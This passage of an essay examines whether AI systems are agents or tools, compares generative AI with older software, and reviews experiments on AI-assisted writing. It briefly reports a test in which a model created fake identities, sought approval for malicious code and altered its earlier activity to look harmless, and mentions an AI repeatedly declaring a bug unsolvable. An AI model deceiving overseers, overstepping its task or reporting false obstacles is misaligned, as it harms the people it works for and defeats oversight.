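The contrast with mechanism is the weakest part of this account. A model set to give nearly repeatable output would come close to counting as a mechanism by Levin's test, even though its learned structure had not changed. Structural agency is about producing content, so a chatbot has it as fully as an AI agent that can send email. The concept is therefore little help in deciding which systems need supervision while they run. But Levin's account does imply that someone should check the output, because Levin argues that fabrication and creative novelty come from the same process and that the system cannot tell them apart.

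### Fourie's three dimensions

Fourie asks what type of agency people mean when they call an AI system an agent. Agency can be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight types. Moral agency depends on intentions and inner motivation. Legal agency is the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions, whether intentionally or not. It differs from legal personhood, which is the capacity to hold rights or duties. For example, a newborn is a legal person but cannot sign a contract.

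| Type of agency | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, moral, human | An adult as the subject of ethics | Conventional |
| Individual, legal, human | An adult who makes contracts and incurs liability | Conventional |
| Collective, legal, non-human | A corporation that owns property and can sue | Conventional |
| Collective, moral, human | A nation that people hold responsible for atrocities | Contested |
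| Collective, legal, human | Joint authors who are liable for libel | Contested |
| Collective, moral, non-human | A corporation that people blame morally, and not only in law | Contested |
| Individual, legal, non-human | An animal, or possibly an AI system | Controversial |
| Individual, moral, non-human | An AI system as a moral agent | Controversial |

Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system is a moral agent, but takes legal agency for AI more seriously. The typology allows either kind of agency to be discussed without assuming the other. Similarly, a corporation can be a legal agent even though philosophers dispute whether it can have intentions.

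One reason to consider legal agency for AI systems comes from a cybersecurity test that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026. While pursuing its assigned goal, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created fake identities and tried to get a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie regards this as anecdotal evidence of "instrumental goals", which nobody programmed but which help a system reach its assigned goal. Fourie suggests that if no particular human decision explains such an action, legal agency for the system could add a layer of accountability without replacing the responsibility of developers, owners and deployers.

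A company is already a legal agent, and a court can hold it liable without tracing the harm to one employee's decision. It is not clear what treating its AI system as a legal agent too would achieve. Fourie compares AI systems with employees, who remain legal agents while working for a company. Unlike employees, however, an AI system has no wages or freedom to lose, and Fourie leaves open what punishing one would mean. Fourie also grants that existing forms of agency may be enough in many cases.

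### The definitions applied

The table below applies these definitions to a simple thermostat, a spell checker with a fixed word list, a chatbot without tools and an AI agent that chooses its own steps.

| What makes it an agent | Thermostat | Spell checker | Chatbot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on intentions and reasons | No | No | Usually no; disputed | Usually no; disputed |
| Maintains itself as a living system does | No | No | No | No |
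| Is interactive, autonomous and adaptive | No | No | Yes to its user, no to its engineer | Yes to its user, no to its engineer |
| Is predictable as a rational agent | Barely | Barely | Yes, with lapses | Yes, with lapses |
| Senses and acts over time toward a goal, affecting what it senses later | Yes | Usually no | Usually no | Yes, while it runs |
| Uses a language model to choose and take actions | No | No | No | Yes |
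| Acts without intelligence (Floridi's 2023 sense) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has structural agency | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has moral agency | No | No | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Could have legal agency | No | No | No | Controversial |

Some entries apply definitions to products newer than the definitions themselves. The chatbot counts as autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense because Floridi counts Menace as autonomous, even though Menace moves only on its turn. The chatbot usually fails Franklin and Graesser's test because it stops after each reply and waits for a person's next input.

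The definitions cannot be ranked from weak to strong, because a thermostat passes Franklin and Graesser's test and fails Levin's, while a chatbot does the reverse. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a chatbot is an agent even if they agree on everything it does.

### Two bad arguments

Because "agent" has so many senses, an argument can change its meaning halfway through. One such argument treats planning as proof of responsibility:

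1. This software is an agent, because it plans and acts toward a goal.
2. Agents are responsible for what they do.
3. Therefore this software is responsible for what it does.

The first statement is true of many AI agents in the computing sense, but the second is false of Köhler's minimal agents, such as young children, who can act but cannot bear moral responsibility. The argument does not show that software able to revise a search query can also be held accountable in court.

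The opposite mistake is to infer safety from the absence of a mind:

1. This software is not an agent, because it has no intentions.
2. Only agents need supervision.
3. Therefore this software needs no supervision.

The second statement is false here. People supervise industrial boilers because of the damage they can do, though nobody thinks a boiler has intentions. An AI agent that can file documents can miss a deadline or disclose a client's secrets, whatever is going on inside it. Likewise, the case for closer controls after the Mythos 5 test does not depend on whether the model intended to deceive anyone.

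"Accountable", like "agent", is used in more than one sense. Floridi calls an artificial agent "accountable" for harm if it is the source of that harm, and compares it to a rescue dog, which can do good without being morally responsible for it. In that sense, people hold software accountable by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Johnson uses "accountability" for a relationship in which one party must explain itself to another. A law firm that called its drafting software "accountable" in Floridi's sense would still owe its client an explanation, which is accountability in Johnson's sense.

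Official definitions can encourage the confusion. *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticizes regulators for "definitional anthropomorphism", or attributing human faculties to software. A European Commission report, for example, describes agentic AI as making "judgment calls", and guidance from New South Wales says that agents can "reason" and "decide". *Mind The Gap* also objects to a warning from the European Data Protection Supervisor that agentic AI might "autonomously determine new uses for personal data", because the wording treats the software like a sentient employee. The wording may well mislead, but the danger exists even if the software is not sentient. An agent searching for evidence could copy a client's medical records into a search query although nobody chose that use of them.

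### Are the thin senses too cheap?

Critics say the less demanding definitions are too easy to satisfy to matter. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca argues that an octopus's tentacles meet Floridi and Sanders's three criteria, so meeting them does not make an AI system an agent in the way a person or an animal is. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects to inferring agency from behavior alone. Very different processes can produce similar behavior, so observers may mistake mimicry for agency and assign responsibility to the wrong party.

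On responsibility, *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues, like Bryson, that people set an AI system's purposes and, like Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, that talk of agents draws attention away from the companies. It adds that even the system's random variation results from a decision by its developers, and that manufacturers and operators modify a system that fails to serve its purposes, as they would any other technical system. A contributor to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) similarly prefers to call such systems "autonomous tools", whose morality depends entirely on people. The critics' strongest argument is that the word "agent" adds nothing to a list of what a program can do except a suggestion that the program might share the blame.

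Part of the critics' argument would also rule out human agents. A partner sets a junior lawyer's assignment, and the junior is still an agent. Dennett would add that evolution gave people their basic desires. A system therefore doesn't lack agency just because its purposes come from outside. But the critics are right that calling software an agent in the thin sense implies nothing about responsibility.

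The features behind the label still matter for supervision. Because an AI agent's actions affect its later input, an early mistake can spread. If the agent misreads a deadline, it may plan all its later work around the wrong date, and a lawyer who sees only the finished brief may not notice.

A thermostat's actions affect its later input too, but it can only turn the heating on or off. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2026), whose work Fourie discusses, capture such differences by replacing the yes-or-no question with a profile of four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. On such a profile, a thermostat scores high on autonomy and low on generality. A chatbot is very general but can do little on its own, while an AI agent with access to a court's filing system may score high on all four. A law firm could reduce that agent's efficacy by withdrawing its permission to file,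 without changing the model.

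## Whether generating text differs in kind from what older software did

Software has always done things its users did not spell out, so anyone who wants special rules for generative AI has to say what has changed. Six proposed differences come up repeatedly. A difference in degree gives users more of something they already had, such as speed. A difference in kind would be a property that older software lacked and that changes what users have to do. A proposed difference is therefore not one of kind if an older program has the same property, or if users of a chatbot without that property would face the same problem.

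### The user does not specify the content

Chatbot users do not specify most of the words in a generated brief, but users of older software often did not specify their results either. Someone who enters 17 × 243 into a calculator probably does not know the answer is 4,131. The request still determines the answer, because only one number is right.

Templates are a closer match to text generation. A lawyer who opens a standard complaint form gets pages the lawyer did not write. But a person wrote them, every user gets the same words, and one careful reading covers all later uses. Mail merge combines a letter with a list of 500 clients and produces 500 letters that nobody has read, but every word comes from the letter or the list.

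Autocomplete is the hardest counterexample to the claim that generating text differs in kind from what older software did. A phone can suggest the next word from learned probabilities, as a chatbot does, and no person wrote the sentence in advance. Chiang (2024) argues in *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art* that ChatGPT has no more intention to communicate than a phone's autocomplete does. But someone using autocomplete accepts or ignores each suggestion and so usually catches a wrong word early, whereas a chatbot's user can accept 3,000 words at once.

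The first difference holds only in that a request leaves many possible outputs open, and no person has chosen among them when the finished text arrives. The programmer Alperen Keles gives the example of asking a model for a note-taking app. An app like Notion, one like Apple Notes or something new would each satisfy the request. Richter and Papadakis (2026) similarly point out in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that several programs that behave differently can fit a vague description equally well.

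Keles acknowledges that people have always made vague requests. They used to make them to other people, who settled the details or asked. A partner who tells a junior lawyer to "oppose the motion" expects the junior to do this. Filling in the details of a vague request is therefore new for software, though people have long done it when work is delegated to them.

### How many of a brief's choices the user makes

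Chiang, who writes fiction, roughly measures how much a request leaves open by assuming that writers make about one choice per word. A 10,000-word story then takes around 10,000 choices, while a 100-word prompt contains about 100, so the software has to make the rest.

The table applies this rule to a 3,000-word brief. Its figures are illustrative and assume that AI grammar correction changes 90 words, that a ten-word instruction produces the 200-word rewritten paragraph, and that the last two briefs start from requests of 100 and 30 words.

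| The brief | Choices the lawyer made | Share of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Typed with spell check | 3,000 | 100% |
| Grammar corrected by AI | 2,910 | 97% |
| One paragraph rewritten by AI | 2,810 | 94% |
| Whole brief drafted from a prompt | 100 | 3% |
| Researched, drafted and filed by an AI agent | 30 | 1% |

The sudden drop after the third row comes partly from the choice of examples. A lawyer who wrote a 1,500-word prompt would be at 50%. The literary blog The Common Reader, objecting to Chiang, points out that repeated prompting also raises the share. Ten follow-up requests of 50 words each would bring the fourth brief to 20%. Chiang does allow for very persistent users, and would call someone an artist if they controlled an image through tens of thousands of words of instructions. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images to arrive at 20 for an exhibition.

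The rule probably gives too much credit to the lawyer who typed the brief, since typed briefs contain standard paragraphs copied from earlier ones. It also counts every choice equally, although which argument to put first matters more than most choices of adjective. Chiang's claim that small choices matter as much as large ones is about art, and he grants in the same essay that most writing is not expected to involve thousands of choices.

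Programmers have a more practical reason to care about small choices. In *Conversation* (Joshi and Fowler, 2025), a discussion between two software developers, Joshi describes the many "micro decisions" involved in writing code, such as what to name a function. Programmers learn how a solution fits together by making these decisions, and Joshi thinks reviewing code after a model has made them is less effective. Similarly, a lawyer drafting an argument may discover in the third paragraph that it doesn't work, a problem that someone who only reads the finished draft can miss.

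There is also a formal measure. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) defines a person's contribution, φ, as the share of the output's information that comes from the person's input:

φ = I(x, y) / I(y)

Here *x* is the input and *y* the output. I(y) is the information in the output, which is greater the less probable the output was, and I(x, y) is the part that the input accounts for. For a single output, the standard definitions of these terms give

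φ = 1 − log P(y | x) / log P(y)

The formula for φ measures how far a request narrows the output, which is different from how much of the output the user decided. If a model would produce a certain brief with probability 2⁻¹²⁰⁰⁰ without the prompt and 2⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰ with it, φ is one half, and the user gets half the credit. But if the software always chose the most probable token, and φ were calculated from that behavior, the output would have probability 1 given the prompt. The user would then get all the credit, even for an eight-word request about a noisy dog.

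### The same request can give different results

Users can learn how a program behaves if it always responds in the same way. duncan.dev's *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction* quotes Fowler, who could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get exactly the same bugs, but cannot store a prompt and expect the same behavior each time.

Haldar replies in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that ordinary computing is full of unpredictable parts. Programs run several tasks at once in varying order and clear unused memory at unpredictable times. But most of these variations affect speed, and programmers work hard to stop them from changing the results. A payroll program that sometimes paid a different salary because its tasks ran in another order would have a bug. Web search is a better example of unpredictable software, since the same query can bring up different pages on different days.

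Developers can also remove the randomness from a language model, although switching off sampling is not quite enough. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment in which a model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

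The answers varied because a server processes many people's requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they calculate, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which is enough to change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. After Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the arithmetic routines so that group size no longer affected the result, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, repeatable output took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown, of about 34%, and an option to make even randomly sampled answers repeatable.

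Repeatability would help someone investigating a bad brief, who could rerun the request and see whether the software had supplied the false citation. It would not help the lawyer much beforehand, because a false citation that appears every time is still false. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* also points out that repeatability lasts only while the prompt and the model stay the same, and vendors keep updating their models. This difference therefore fails the second part of the test, because the user would have to check the same things even if the software were repeatable.

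### Nobody can read off why an output appeared

When find-and-replace changes the wrong word, an engineer can trace the change to a command and a line of code. Nobody can explain a generated paragraph that way by reading the model's billions of parameters.

A compiler translates a program into instructions the processor can execute, often rearranging it heavily for speed. Most programmers could not explain the resulting machine code, but a compiler engineer can follow each transformation, so an explanation exists even if the user doesn't know it. Search ranking is different, at least where it relies on a model trained on data. Its engineers can test how the ranking responds to changes, but they may have no readable rule that explains why one page came fourth.

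Opaque software was in professional use before generative AI. According to the kernel developer Ted Ts'o, in a message reprinted in LWN's *Quote of the week* (2026), neural networks were helping to choose bug fixes for long-term versions of Linux as early as 2018, years before ChatGPT.

Opacity matters less when the user can check the result independently. A lawyer who doubts a citation can look up the case without knowing how the software produced it. A search engine hides the reasons for its ranking but gives the user the pages to read. Chen (2025), in *Beyond Tools*, worries that with AI summaries of search results, users no longer gather the sources or judge their credibility. Hiring software is harder to check. A recruiter can verify an applicant's degree but can't look up whether the applicant ranked 40th should have been fourth.

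### Errors look like correct work

Haskell's *AI Is Not Just a Tool* contrasts obvious failures, such as a blurred photograph, with a model that wrongly flags a teacher as a cheater, where nothing in the output shows the error. But older software could also hide its errors. If a formula in a spreadsheet of a client's losses leaves out the last row, the wrong total looks just like a correct one.

The spreadsheet's error is in a particular cell, where anyone can click and see which rows the formula adds. Once someone corrects the formula, the total stays right. A generated brief might contain one false citation among twenty good ones, and correcting it doesn't prevent false citations in the next brief.

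Generated errors can also differ from the ones reviewers expect. Corbet (2025), in *Supporting kernel development with large language models*, reports that the Linux developer Sasha Levin (not the Levin who proposed "structural agency") has said that models sometimes make up kernel functions. A reader commenting on the article wrote that this is awkward for reviewers because they assume good faith and look for mistakes that well-meaning people make. Such people, the commenter noted, do not invent a whole set of functions and then write a professional, well-documented patch that uses them.

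*Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), an article by the software security company Trail of Bits, describes a convincing error of this sort. A developer's copy of Vendetect, a program that detects plagiarized code, had crashed. Anthropic's model Claude attributed the crash to a function that repeatedly calls itself, rewrote the function and submitted a detailed explanation. The reviewer, who had written the original function, found the explanation plausible. The rewrite stopped the crash, but Vendetect no longer produced any output. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which the developer's Mac could not distinguish.

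People also make plausible errors, as when a junior programmer misdiagnoses a bug. But polish used to be some evidence of effort, since tidy headings and consistent citations in a brief suggested that somebody had spent time on it. Generative AI produces polish with almost no human effort, so readers can no longer infer much from it. This large change in degree affects everyone who reads professional documents, including people who never use AI.

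### One program serves almost any task

A chatbot's risks are hard to assess in advance because it can draft a complaint, translate a letter and write a program. But word processors and spreadsheets are general too. A word processor can hold any document, and spreadsheets have handled everything from payrolls to laboratory results.

Older software left the user to supply the expertise. Someone writing a brief on tax law in a word processor has to know some tax law. A generative model can supply much of the content. Corbet reports that the Linux team responsible for cataloguing security flaws wanted its scripts in Rust, a programming language its members did not know well, so it had language models rewrite them. A commenter on the article describes a colleague, a planner with little knowledge of programming, who used AI to make a working Excel tool. The tool's code ran to eight pages, which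 the commenter rewrote in two.

This is useful, and the commenter was glad to have a working demonstration of what the planner needed. But it removes an accidental safeguard. People who could produce a document with older software usually knew enough to notice when it was badly wrong. Now people can produce work in fields where they could not recognize a mistake. Some older software was also general-purpose, but generative AI does not require its user to understand the task.

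### It can act without a person approving each step

Older software also acted without a person approving each step. One click can send all 500 letters in a mail merge, and an email rule can forward a client's messages to the wrong person for years. In both cases, somebody fixed the steps beforehand, whereas an AI agent chooses them as it goes.

This difference separates AI agents from both older software and text generators, because a chatbot without tools cannot act outside the conversation. It also changes what the user has to do. In August 2026 Torvalds described a difficult debugging session in a message quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The AI declared the bug unsolvable several times and proposed writing a report instead, but it kept adding debugging code and analyzing the results when Torvalds pushed. Compilers also stop before the work is finished, but they stop because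 the code breaks a rule, and they usually point to the line. Torvalds had to decide, as a supervisor would, whether to accept that the task was hopeless.

### The compiler comparison

Programmers who regard AI as one more tool often compare it to a compiler. At a conference in 2025, Sasha Levin called a language model the next generation of "fancy compiler". Early programmers wrote assembly language, in which each instruction corresponds closely to one the processor executes. When higher-level languages appeared, some of them sneered that real developers decided for themselves where the processor kept each value, but eventually they gave up that control and got more done. Levin sees AI as the next step, flawed but good enough to make programmers more productive. Levin's example was a Linux patch that a model had written in full and that Levin had reviewed and tested.

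TechRadar's *'AI is a great tool, but it's a tool'* reports that Torvalds first programmed by writing down the numbers that a processor reads, and later adopted assemblers and compilers. He gets angry when people say that AI writes 99% of their code, because by that reasoning compilers write all of it. Haldar writes in *LLMs are compilers* that programmers today rarely need to inspect a compiler's output, and expects models to become as reliable as compilers.

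The comparison with compilers shows that giving up control need not mean giving up responsibility. Nobody thinks less of programmers for letting a compiler choose where the processor stores each value. The comparison also shows that "the software wrote most of it" means little unless one says which choices the software made.

Trail of Bits replies that a compiler has to preserve a program's meaning while changing its form. Its article gives the example of a short C function that adds one to a number. Three leading models translated the function into Python in the same way, and all changed its meaning. In C, the result is undefined if the number becomes too large for its allotted space, whereas Python allocates more space. The models could not have inferred what the original programmer wanted in that case, because the code did not specify it.

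This example also shows that C leaves gaps, which compilers fill in. Trail of Bits gives the further case of encryption code, which should take the same time for every input because an attacker may be able to work out a password from small differences in timing. C had no way to express this requirement, so programmers resorted to assembly language to stop compilers from breaking it. Compilers, like models, can therefore change something that matters to the programmer.

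Keles has a better account of the difference, which is that a model has to fill gaps in a request written in English. This would be true even if models were deterministic and reliable. A programming language's definition specifies what a program must do and what the compiler may decide, so a programmer can know which choices the compiler will make. English has no such definition. Someone who asks for a note-taking app has not said what should happen when two people edit the same note, and may not realize that the model has decided it for them.

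The comparison with compilers should hold if the specification fully determines what the program does. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes a language in which the programmer writes only specifications, a model writes the code, and the system requires a proof that each specification is unambiguous. Programmers can then leave the generated code unread and regenerate it at any time, as they can with compiled code. The method still takes a lot of resources, and *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of work on models and compilers, says that rigorously verifying every transformation at scale does too and remains an open problem. But *Djinnlang* shows that the same kind of model can be a compiler stage in one use and an author of open-ended content in another. Legal briefs will stay in the second category, because nobody can write an unambiguous specification of a persuasive argument.

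Torvalds's own practice falls somewhere between the two. According to TechRadar, he reads AI-generated code and says that programmers must understand the end result as well as their prompts. The Linux project also records AI assistance in a way that it does not record the use of a compiler. *AI in Linux* (DeVault, 2026) counted just over 1,200 changes labeled "Assisted-by", most of them apparently written with the help of language models. *Linus Torvalds Says He Likes Using AI* (Rudra, 2026) reported that in October a set of Torvalds's own changes credited Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Such credits suggest that programmers who call AI a tool find some of its contributions worth recording, though they do not prove a difference in kind.

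### Gradual change and differences in kind

Critics of AI rules argue that no line can be justified because many small steps separate spell check from an AI agent. Ts'o made a version of this argument against a ban on AI-assisted code in Linux, saying that neural networks have been choosing fixes for years, so a loosely worded ban would mean going back to a very old version of the system. This is a good objection to a vague definition of "AI", but it does not show that choosing an existing fix is the same as writing a new one. Two things can differ even if there is no exact point where one becomes the other.

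Gradual growth can also produce new problems. Joshi and Fowler quote Fred Brooks, an early authority on software projects, who believed that large projects have management problems "different in kind from small ones" because people have to divide the work. A team that grows from one programmer to a hundred comes to need meetings to agree on a design, even though no particular hire creates that need.

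Ilya Levin, who proposed structural agency, argues that generative AI breaks more deeply with earlier computing. Conventional computers manipulate codes, and people supply the meaning. But in a language model's many-dimensional space, the positions themselves carry meaning. Levin argues that such spaces have properties that emerge only when the number of dimensions crosses certain thresholds.

One of Levin's examples shows a more gradual change. If each coordinate of a point is a random number from a standard bell curve, the point's distance from the center is typically about √n, where n is the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, that distance varies by around 42% of its average. The variation falls to about 10% in 50 dimensions and 3% in 500, where almost every point is about 22.4 units from the center. The results for three and 500 dimensions are very different, but there is no abrupt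 change at any number in between. The argument is also too broad, because it applies to the neural networks that selected Linux fixes, which turned their input into long lists of numbers but generated no text.

A clearer difference in kind is what the user has to check. After using find-and-replace, a lawyer checks whether the software carried out the command. After AI corrects the grammar or rewrites a paragraph, the lawyer can still compare the result with the original. A brief drafted from a short prompt has no original, and the prompt is too vague to check the brief against. The lawyer has to judge whether the content is true and the argument is good, as a partner does with a junior's draft. Lawyers have to make that judgment once for a template, but again for every document they generate.

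Regulators can write rules before philosophers agree about this. Drunk-driving laws set a blood alcohol limit, although a driver just above it does not differ in kind from one just below it. Such a rule needs a measure that tracks the danger and that people can apply. The share of words a person chose is a poor measure on both counts, because nobody can reliably work it out from a finished brief, and a one-word grammar correction can do serious damage while leaving the lawyer's share near 100%.

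Rules can instead depend on specific events, such as the software adding a factual claim or legal authority that no person supplied, or gaining the ability to send or file something. A rewritten paragraph that cites a case no person supplied would meet the first condition, even though the lawyer wrote 94% of the brief.

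## What experiments show about people who write or delegate with software

Definitions of "tool" and "agent" do not settle whether software changes what its users write, think or are willing to do. Experiments can test this, but what their results show depends on the comparison group. If people who write with AI differ from people who type in a plain text editor, the AI is probably the cause. If the comparison group used no software, an older program might have had the same effect.

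### Word processors changed writing too

Writers did not regard the word processor as neutral when it arrived. According to the University of Maryland, Matthew Kirschenbaum's *Track Changes* (2016), a literary history of word processing, records fears that the computer would make writing worse or replace the writer. A review of the book in The New Atlantis recounts a different worry from the novelist Anne Rice, that a writer who can revise endlessly has no excuse except a lack of talent for failing to produce the perfect book. In a 1985 radio interview, quoted by Portela (2016) in *Processing Words, or Suspended Inscriptions Written with Light*, Rice imagined the machine asking, "what do you want me to do?", a question that a chatbot actually prints.

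*The Word Processor as an Instructional Tool* (Bangert-Drowns, 1993) combined 32 studies in which two groups of students received identical writing instruction but only one group used word processors. The students with word processors wrote better, and weaker writers gained most. Students with word processors also wrote longer documents, but they did not like writing any more than the others did.

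A later review, by Goldberg, Russell and Cook, in *The Effect of Computers on Student Writing*, covered 26 studies from 1992 to 2002 that compared schoolchildren writing on computers and on paper. It reported the differences as effect sizes, a measure that most of the AI experiments use too:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

Children who used computers scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on writing quality than children who used paper (d = 0.41), where the standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average child with a computer wrote better than about 66% of the children with paper. Children with computers also wrote longer texts (d = 0.50). Six studies of revision had mixed results, which is surprising because easier revision was the word processor's most obvious advantage.

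These studies tested students, so they provide little evidence about experienced lawyers. But they show that an ordinary instrument can change how much and how well people write. Evidence that AI affects writing is therefore not enough to establish that it differs from a word processor. One possible difference is that AI affects which opinions people express, because it can suggest sentences and a word processor cannot.

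### Suggestions that change opinions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT, and could accept them word by word. Hidden instructions made the suggestions favor social media for one group and oppose it for the other. A separate panel of 500 people then judged which side each sentence took.

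People whose assistant was set to favor social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the opposite assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. The difference in expressed opinion was d = 0.5. The effect was largest among those who wrote fastest, so some participants probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. But it was still d = 0.34 among people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences.

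The assistant also affected what people said they believed. In a survey after the task, 45% of those whose assistant favored social media said it was good for society, against 35% of the control group (d = 0.22). Few participants noticed the bias, and even when the assistant's suggestions contradicted their own views, only 30% recognized that the suggestions were unbalanced.

The control group was in effect using a basic word processor, so this experiment separated the effect of AI suggestions from that of ordinary typing. It could not show whether the suggestions had to come from an interactive assistant, because a printed list of one-sided arguments might have worked just as well. Several of the same researchers tested this in two follow-up experiments, reported in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025), which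 appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026.

In the first of two experiments that Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some wrote unaided, some received suggestions that favored testing, and some read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. The suggestions moved opinions nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with unaided writing, more than the list did. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words.

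In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who used the biased assistant moved toward its bias, while those of the control group did not. Warning people about the bias beforehand did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling them afterward. This suggests that a notice in the software may not protect its users.

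In these experiments, the list of arguments most resembles older software that supplies text, such as templates or standard phrases. The first experiment therefore suggests that interactive suggestions influence people more than fixed text does. It did not test the simple word prediction that phones had before large language models, so part of the effect may predate generative AI. The researchers also deliberately biased their assistants and measured opinions only over a short period. Commercial products may be less biased, but people use them for much longer.

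The slant of an AI assistant's suggestions may not matter much to a lawyer opposing a motion, who already has a side to argue. It matters more in a memo advising a client whether to settle. If the software keeps completing sentences in favor of settling, the lawyer may come to believe that settling is best and sincerely present this as independent advice.

### Text that becomes more alike

AI suggestions can change how people write even when nobody has set the software to promote a view. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, gave four short writing tasks to 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Participants described a favorite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks off. About half wrote unaided, and the rest received suggestions of up to ten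 words from GPT-4o.

The suggestions cut the average time per task by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans. They also made Indian and American essays more alike. The researchers converted each essay into a list of numbers representing its content and style, and compared the lists. Average similarity between the two groups' essays, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it (d = 0.44). Indian writers moved toward unaided American writing more than Americans moved toward unaided Indian writing, with effects of 0.22 and 0.12.

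The assistant always first suggested pizza or sushi as a favorite food and Christmas as a favorite festival. Unaided essays about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, whereas essays written with AI tended toward generic remarks about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The leave request is more relevant to professional writing because it did not ask about culture. A statistical classifier correctly identified whether an Indian or an American had written the email 83% of the time when the writers worked unaided, but only 60% of the time when they had AI suggestions.

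The result can't be explained only by the AI correcting the grammar of people writing in a second language. Agarwal and colleagues used a conventional grammar checker and found no significant drop in the Indian writers' errors. The size of the effect is less certain than the published statistics imply, because the main significance test treated 6,960 pairs of essays as independent, although only 118 people wrote them and each essay appeared in dozens of pairs.

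This study also compared writing with AI suggestions to writing without them, which separates the effect of the suggestions from that of the word processor. Templates also make documents alike, and far more thoroughly. But lawyers who fill in a template know they are using a standard form, while a writer who accepts suggestions a few words at a time may believe the result is in their own style.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can avoid this problem by writing a first draft themselves and then editing it with AI. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised a first draft using comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three language models, with instructions that ranged from making general revisions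 to correcting only the grammar.

The students' own revisions changed the meaning of the essays a little and in various directions, while the models' revisions changed it more and all in much the same direction, even when the instruction was to correct only grammar. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. A grammar edit reversed the comparison to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, so the sentence contradicted itself.

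This is close to a direct comparison between AI editing and revision in a word processor, and it supports the earlier warning that small edits can reverse a legal meaning. The result calls for caution because the models received the expert's comments even when told to correct only grammar, and some of those comments concerned content, so their instructions were mixed. They were also small, cheap models that newer ones now outperform. Still, a lawyer who clicks "fix grammar" should compare the two versions, since the command may also change the argument.

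Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a randomized trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. About half of the participants with access to a chatbot let it generate much of their text, and essays by these heavy users were neutral nearly 70% more often. But the researchers randomized only access to the chatbot, and participants chose how much to use it. People with no firm view may have been more willing to let the chatbot write for them, in which case it did not make them neutral.

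The same problem affects the evidence from professional work. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews of papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference. AI had reportedly written or heavily edited 21% of the reviews. These reviews gave scores one point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. Reviewers who use a chatbot to write their reviews may be less demanding to begin with, so the software might not account for the whole difference.

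### Whether the text feels like one's own

Heavy users in the same trial were significantly more likely to say that their essay was less creative and not in their own voice. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier studies in which writing suggestions often reduced people's satisfaction and their sense of owning the text. This is unsurprising where the software made most of the choices.

People who feel less ownership of a text do not necessarily rewrite it to make it theirs. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) tested generic AI suggestions and coaching from an AI persona. With either kind of help, people kept more AI text and made fewer edits. The generic suggestions also slightly lowered the quality of the writing, while the reduction with coaching was smaller and could have been due to chance. Personalizing the help led people to keep a little more AI text but did not meaningfully change how much they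 edited.

None of these results shows whether AI weakens people's sense of ownership more than a template does. Someone who fills in a standard contract probably does not feel like its author either, and an experiment would have to include such a group for comparison. A lawyer who feels no attachment to a generated brief is still responsible for it. The practical danger is that people take less care over text that does not feel like theirs, and the lower number of edits is consistent with that.

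### Delegation and dishonesty

An assistant that suggests sentences influences a person who is still writing, whereas a person who delegates hands over the task and some of its choices. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) investigated whether people are more willing to cheat when a machine does it for them.

Participants took a standard test of honesty. They saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent for each point they reported. Nothing stopped them from reporting a higher number than they saw. Everyone saw the same rolls, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The stakes are tiny, but people's behavior in this task predicts some real misconduct, including riding public transportation without paying.

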